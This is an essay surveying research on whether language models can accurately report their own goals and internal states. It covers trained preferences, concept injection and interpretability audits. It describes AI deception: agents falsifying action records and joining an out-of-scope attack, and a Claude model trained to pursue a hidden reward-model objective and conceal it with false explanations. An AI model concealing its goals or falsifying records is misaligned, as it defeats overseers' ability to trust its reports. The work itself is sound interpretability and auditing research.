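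METR's investigators inferred the agents' motives much as Hume says a spectator infers a person's, except that they could also read what the agents wrote while acting. METR warns that a small share of the activity was missing from the records and that its staff delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. About 7% of the records contained actions that agents had falsified, although the cases the investigators saw were minor. The agents showed little interest in falsifying their reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to look at it. Their reasoning is therefore somewhat better evidence of their aims than text written to satisfy the scorer.

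The investigators also asked why agents joined an attack that they recognised in their reasoning as outside their task. They cite the agents' belief that the research would be broadly useful and their general inclination to help other agents. An agent could have written down both reasons and acted on only one, just as Larry could have wanted both a haircut and a cream soda but acted on only one desire. Rerunning the agents without requests for help from others could test this, but the investigators had no access to the main model involved.

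## Whether AI systems can report the goals and states that drive them

OpenAI's agents wrote about their aims while they were acting, but people can also ask a model what it is trying to do. The answer is its stated goal. Its operative goal is the aim that predicts its behaviour across situations and that, if changed, would change that behaviour. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar definition, in which a model has an objective if it behaves consistently with pursuing it in a wide variety of settings, including ones that were not in its training.

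An AI system's stated goals can differ from the goals that drive it because training can shape the two separately. Suppose a company trains a shopping assistant on thousands of examples that include the sentence "I recommend whatever suits you best", then rewards it for selling expensive products. The assistant may learn both to say the sentence and to favor expensive products, which would make its description of itself false. If the company had rewarded good advice instead, the description would be true, but the assistant would have learned it from the same examples, so the report would still not be grounded in its actual goal. Researchers therefore learn more from a model's reports if they give it a preference without teaching it how to describe that preference.

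### Preferences that nobody described to the model

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Morris was one of the researchers, and the method resembles the one in his studies of homes and films. The researchers invented 100 characters, each with one type of decision to make and five weights drawn at random between −100 and 100. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos, and his weights were as likely to favour low ceilings as high ones. The researchers trained the models on 50 choices by each character, without ever including the weights in the examples.

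The researchers then had each model make new choices for Macbeth and estimated the weights behind them. They asked the model in separate conversations how heavily it was weighting each attribute, so, unlike a person in Morris's studies, it couldn't look back at its choices. The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without this training, the same models' correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos doesn't explain the result.

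Next, the researchers trained the models to report the weights of half the characters, and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Correlations also rose for 100 new characters whose choices were not part of the training, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The result for new characters may be more useful, since developers mostly want to know about preferences they didn't deliberately give a model. It is also harder to interpret, because ordinary assumptions about what a character would like could shape both the choices and the reports.

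These correlations don't require much detail in the reports, though Plunkett and colleagues describe them as detailed and quantitative. Suppose a model could report only whether each attribute counted for or against an option, and always answered 100 or −100. Weights spread evenly between −100 and 100 have an average size of 50 and a standard deviation of about 57.7, so the model's reports would correlate with them at about 0.87 (50 ÷ 57.7). A model could reach 0.75 by getting the direction right for about 93% of attributes, with no information about their relative importance. The researchers compare their result with the correlation of about 0.80 that Morris found for people, but people choosing a home usually already know that they prefer a good kitchen to a bad one.

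The method comes from an earlier experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained models on examples of broader tendencies, such as seeking or avoiding risk. Plunkett and colleagues report that those models could describe their new tendencies with significant accuracy, although the questions contained no hints about them.

Neither experiment shows that the models observed anything about how they chose. Training on Macbeth's choices may have separately changed the model's choices and what it says about Macbeth. Its choices and reports would then agree because training caused both. Plunkett and colleagues accept this possibility and don't claim that their models introspect. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) distinguish such stored self-knowledge from monitoring in real time. A woman might similarly say that she is impatient because her family has always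 told her so. She may be right, even though she hasn't noticed her impatience affecting any particular decision.

### Reports that become accurate later

If the same training produced the choices and the reports separately, one could appear without the other. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) found this in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* when they repeated the experiment with Qwen3-32B, a model whose internal workings researchers can inspect, and saved copies of it during training. In an early copy, choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but reports correlated with choices at only 0.25. In a later copy, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. They had trained the model only on choices, so its reports became accurate without any examples to imitate.

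A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one before. When Atkinson and colleagues removed the effects of training one layer at a time, they found that the later copy stored the preferences five or six layers sooner than the early copy. They suspect that a preference must be stored early enough for the parts of the model that put things into words to use it.

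They tested this on the smaller Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers. When they trained all the layers, the model learned to choose well but not to report accurately. Its reports were markedly better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers. This is better evidence than the comparison between the two copies, because the researchers controlled where the model could store the preference. In Google's Gemma models they found no delay between accurate choices and accurate reports, although the Gemma model that reported accurately also stored its preferences early. Two small Qwen models tended to report the opposite of the preferences their choices showed, and the researchers could not explain why.

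They also looked for a shared cause of choices and reports. They trained 32 pairs of models, giving both models in a pair the same character and the same examples. Both models chose well, but only one reported accurately. The researchers estimated how much each part of the new training contributed to a model's choices and to its reports, then compared the two patterns. The average similarity, where 1 means identical, was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the others. In the accurate models, switching on the few parts that mattered most for either choosing or reporting also restored much of the training's effect on the other.

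This is some evidence that the accurate reports were grounded, because the same parts of the model influenced both the choice and its description. But all the accurate models in this comparison were built on the later copy of Qwen3-32B and all the inaccurate ones on the early copy, so other differences between the copies may have contributed to the result. The scores of the two groups also overlapped, so a low score doesn't show that an individual model's reports are ungrounded. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", as the invented Ines would be if she were only repeating what people usually like.

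### A model trained to hide its objective

Plunkett's models had no reason to hide Macbeth's preferences about condos, but Marks and colleagues trained a model to conceal what it was doing. Companies often train a chatbot using a reward model, another AI system that scores answers roughly as a person would. The researchers made up 52 errors and wrote documents claiming that reward models make them. One was that reward models give recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on these documents, then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the errors.

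The model also began to exploit the other five. When the researchers gave it a news article about another error, it sometimes exploited that one too, even while answering a question about something else. It did so more often when the article was about reward models than when it described a similar preference among, for example, mathematicians. Models that had not been trained on the documents showed much less of this behaviour. These results are good evidence that a goal of getting high scores from reward models drove the model's behaviour. That goal predicts its behaviour better than a list of 47 habits does, and changing the model's information about reward models changed what it did.

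At first, the model would sometimes state this goal when asked to explain itself. The researchers then taught it that reward models penalize such admissions, and trained it to resist questions designed to elicit them. This training changed the reasons the model gave but not the goal it acted on. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), the model would now give a vague answer about depth of flavour when asked why it had put chocolate in a sushi recipe.

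Four teams who didn't know about the training then investigated the model. Three could search its training data, and each found the crucial documents after 1.5 to 31 hours of total work. The fourth team, which could only question the model, spent more than 70 hours, never found the objective, and identified fewer than 15% of the related behaviours.

Questioning did reveal something about the model, which rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10 on average when the fourth team asked. But the rating didn't show that the model was trying to please reward models, because a model that flattered its users might give the same answer. The model could also list all 52 errors if someone asked about the fictional Oxford study that had supposedly discovered them, but the team had no way of knowing to ask about it.

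Another team got further by writing the start of the model's answer as if it came from a private notepad: "As I plan my response, I should remember not to mention". Some of the model's continuations mentioned reward models, which suggests that its explanation about flavour was closer to concealment than to sincere confabulation. However, the team's own words had already implied that there was something to hide.

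The researchers got clearer evidence about the chocolate by looking inside the model. As it wrote a recipe, some of its internal activity was associated with cooking and some with the errors of reward models. They switched the second kind on and off and showed that it caused the model to add chocolate. An explanation that cited only flavour therefore left out an actual cause.

Marks and colleagues warn that their game may have been unrealistically easy for teams with the training data, because some documents stated the key facts outright. A real model might acquire an unwanted goal from many examples that never mention it. Questioning a real model could be easier, though, if nobody has trained it to keep a secret. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) have since released a similar model, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, so that other researchers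 can try their own methods.

### Correct reports that bypass the state

A model can also misdescribe itself when nobody has trained it to conceal anything. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined how a Claude model works out its answers. When asked how it had added two numbers, the model described the method children learn at school, adding the units and carrying the one, but its internal calculations worked differently. One could, for example, add 36 and 59 without carrying by estimating that the total is in the nineties and separately working out that it ends in 5.

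The model has presumably learned how people add from many texts, few of which could describe how a language model does it. Its explanation fits Nisbett and Wilson's theory that people explain themselves using beliefs they share with others. But the model is wrong only about its method. The two numbers did cause the answer, and changing either would have changed it. Similarly, a person who instantly answers "12" to 7 + 5 can't say how her brain produced the number, but she is right that she said it because of the question.

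Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, studied a much simpler kind of self-report. They trained language models to report how active one of their own artificial neurons had been at a particular word. After ordinary training, the reports were accurate on new text. The researchers then replaced the neuron's activity with a value they chose while the model was reading. For many neurons, especially those in later layers, the reports did not track the new value.

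The models had learned to predict the neuron's activity from something else that usually accompanied it. For example, if a neuron is active whenever the text mentions food, a model can report high activity when it reads "bread" without using the neuron. Tang and colleagues call this "causal bypass". Some neurons in early layers did influence the reports after ordinary training, particularly when the word came just before the question.

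The researchers largely fixed the problem by including altered values in the training. The model had to report whatever number they had put in, so guessing from the text no longer worked. Its reports then followed both natural and altered activity, and were more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text, such as Bengali. But this worked only for neurons and layers included in the training.

This experiment closely matches the test for whether Ines's report is grounded, which was to make noise stop mattering to her and see whether she stopped mentioning it. It also affects how we should read the rise to 0.75 in Plunkett's experiment, because training a model on accurate reports can make its reports more accurate without making them depend on the state they describe.

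### Putting a concept into a model

Tang's models could report a neuron only after special training. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether ordinary Claude models could notice a change to their internal activity. In one test, he recorded a model's activity as it read text in capital letters, then subtracted its activity on a comparison text to get a pattern for "all caps". He told the model that someone might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it noticed anything.

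Claude Opus 4.1 answered that it noticed what appeared to be an injected thought, related to loudness or shouting. When Lindsey injected nothing, it said it detected none. At the best layer and injection strength, Opus 4.1 and the slightly older Opus 4 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. They did better than the other models in the study, but Lindsey stresses that failures of introspection remain the norm.

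He proposes four criteria for calling such a report introspective:

- Accuracy: the description of the internal state is true.
- Grounding: the description would have been different if the state had been different.
- Internality: the state affects the description directly, and the model doesn't work it out by reading what it has already written.
- Metacognitive representation: the model registers something about its own state before describing it.

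The last criterion excludes a case that would otherwise look convincing. Suppose a researcher asks a model what it is thinking about while pushing it towards the word "love". The model may write "I am thinking about" and then "love", because that is now the most likely word. The sentence is true and grounded, but the model may not have represented the fact that it had love in mind before it wrote the word. Lindsey therefore asked whether the model noticed an injected thought, since a push towards "shouting" doesn't by itself make the model answer "yes".

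The experiments provide good evidence of grounding, since Lindsey changed only the internal activity and the answer changed with it. Opus 4.1 also reported the injection before it had written anything that it could have inferred the concept from. Lindsey accepts that he has only indirect evidence for the last criterion, and warns that the models may have invented much of what they added. For example, Opus 4.1 described the injected thought as "overly intense", and nobody could check whether that was true.

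Another of his tests resembles Wegner and Wheatley's experiment with the moving cursor. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation, where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model said it was an accident. When he repeated the test after adding the pattern for "bread" to the model's activity just before the inserted word, the model accepted the word as intentional. Lindsey had written the word both times, so the model was wrong about the cause even though it based its claim on its earlier activity. Similarly, students who had just heard "swan" said they had intended a stop that someone else had forced.

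### Noticing a change and knowing where it came from

Singh and colleagues think Lindsey's detection test supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to. In his trials, the only unusual thing that ever happened was that someone altered the model's activity, so a model could pass by detecting anything odd. They added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. Four openly available models often still reported that their activity had been altered, even when the instructions explained the difference. Singh and colleagues couldn't test Lindsey's models this way because outsiders can't alter their activity.

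One demanding standard for introspection requires that a report depend on internal states in a way the input alone can't explain, and that the model represent something about those states. For example, a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever a measure of activity passes a threshold. The rule could be very reliable, but like a smoke alarm, it wouldn't be monitoring its own states.

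Their new trials are evidence that the models can't tell where a change came from, but weaker evidence that they can't detect a change at all. Some of Desmurget's patients similarly reported a real urge to move without knowing that an electrode had caused it.

Singh and colleagues have a stronger case against another kind of experiment. Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's internal activity, showed the model some examples, and found that it could sort new sentences correctly. For comparison, Singh and colleagues gave the same task to a simple program that received only information about the words in each sentence, much as Morris's study used paid observers. The program did at least as well as the model. When the groups were unrelated to what the sentences meant, the model did little better than it would have by always naming the larger group.

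*Looking Inward* (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own answers to imagined questions. They predicted these properties better than other models trained on the same data, and they adjusted their predictions when researchers changed the models' behaviour. However, Plunkett and colleagues point out that a model could do this by working out its answer and then describing it. Similarly, a woman can predict that she would take a quiet flat by imagining the choice, without knowing whether the quiet or the rent would decide it.

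Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, designed a harder version of Lindsey's test. They showed a model the same text each time, containing ten labelled words, and added a concept to its activity at one of the words or at none. The model had to answer with the label of the affected word or with "none". They scored only the first piece of text it produced, so it couldn't use its own writing as a clue.

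| Model | Named the right word after an injection | Said "none" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten words would be right 10% of the time. These averages somewhat overstate the models' ability, because Zou and colleagues tested only concepts that each model had located well in earlier trials. Results also differed widely between formats. When the labels were digits in a shuffled order, LLaMA said "none" in only 13% of the trials without an injection, so it usually reported a change that hadn't happened.

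The researchers then traced how the change affected the answer by examining attention heads, the parts of a model that bring in information from other positions in the text. One small group, which they call gate heads, influenced whether the model reported a change. When they reset these heads to their values from a run without an injection, the model said "none" more often, even if information about the location was still available. One or two "router" heads in a later layer helped select the word. When the researchers pointed these heads at a different word, the model most often named that word, though the effect was weaker in Gemma.

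Zou and colleagues reply to Singh that detecting an odd internal change can be a form of introspection, provided that the report is grounded and internal. Much of this dispute is about what "introspection" means. If it requires only access that an observer lacks, these models have a narrow and unreliable form of it, since an observer could not have detected the change from the text. But identifying the word where something changed is still far from reporting a goal.

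### Identifying a state without explaining it

A different approach is to translate a model's internal activity into English instead of relying on its self-reports. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, use two modified copies of a model. One turns a pattern of activity into a short description, and the other tries to rebuild the pattern from that description. The description scores higher when the rebuilt pattern is closer to the original.

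Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a high score doesn't make a description true. The police may be able to find a suspect described as "the man in the red hat" even if the suspect is a woman, but they can't learn from it what she did. Similarly, a description may contain enough clues to rebuild the pattern but misstate its effect on the model. The developers kept the descriptions readable by first training on summaries written by Claude and then penalising departures from that style, but this doesn't make the descriptions accurate.

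One such description is that the model believes someone is testing it. As expected, this description became less common when Anthropic's researchers made prompts more realistic, and more common when they made them less so. Šekrst and Geld accept that some state inside the model responds to the difference. But a state that tracked only artificial wording or the usual layout of a test would respond the same way.

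They prefer a standard in which researchers alter a state and check whether the model's answer changes as the explanation predicts. Their example comes from earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model showed activity associated with Texas before it answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced this with activity for California, it answered "Sacramento". If the activity had stood for something else, such as large cities, they would have had no reason to expect that answer. The method is slow, however, because each question takes a lot of work.

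The developers of natural language autoencoders also used such changes. In one case, the description of a model's activity implied that even numbers would earn a reward. They edited "rewarded" to "penalized", rebuilt the activity from both versions and added the difference to the model, which changed its choices. Šekrst and Geld reply that the state could be a belief, a record of the instructions or simply a leaning towards certain answers. This is a fair objection to calling the state a belief, but it matters less for whether the description names an actual cause, since changing the state changed the choices.

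### Applying the arguments about people to models

Hume's point that nobody perceives a motive producing an act seems to hold for models too. Researchers can't tell from a single choice whether a model would have chosen differently if the ceilings had been different, but they can rerun the choice with other ceilings, or change the preference itself and keep the ceilings the same. This lets them test Hume's second definition of a cause directly, whereas with people they usually have to rely on observed regularities.

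Nisbett and Wilson's doubts apply to models at least as strongly as to people. As Lindsey notes, models learn from texts in which people describe their own thoughts, so they can describe an inner process convincingly whether or not they have access to it. A fluent account is therefore very weak evidence of introspection. But researchers can give a model random preferences, which it can't infer from shared beliefs. They can't do the same with a person and be sure she hasn't noticed acquiring the preferences.

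Researchers can ask a model about its preferences in a new conversation, so that it can't infer them from its recent choices, as a person might. Removing what it learned in training is harder. The model may have stored "Macbeth likes low ceilings" as a fact, just as a woman may have a settled idea of herself as someone who likes quiet. Either description could remain after the preference had changed.

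The split-brain patient P.S. had nothing to gain from his story about the chicken shed, so it was reasonable to assume he was sincere. That assumption is less safe with a model, because developers can reward it thousands of times for giving a particular account of itself. Marks and colleagues did this on purpose, but a company could do it by accident if the people or systems scoring its model's answers prefer pleasant explanations to true ones.

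Moran's argument about making up one's mind applies only partly to AI systems. A person who is asked what she wants can decide on the spot, and her answer may guide what she does for years. After a model outputs a statement that it will put quiet first, it may choose quiet flats for the rest of the conversation because the statement is now part of its input. If the model keeps no memory of the conversation, the statement will not affect the next one. The stated goal could then cause the model's behaviour in one conversation but be a poor guide to the goal that drives its behaviour in general.

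Altering a model's internal states, like stimulating a patient's brain, may produce a state that never occurs naturally or change several things at once. Tang and colleagues found that their models used partly different attention heads to report altered activity and natural activity. A model might therefore use one mechanism to report an injected concept correctly and another to describe its ordinary states. Tang and colleagues count a model's reports as faithful only if they are accurate in both situations. So far they have shown this for small signals, such as the activity of a neuron, which are much simpler than a goal.
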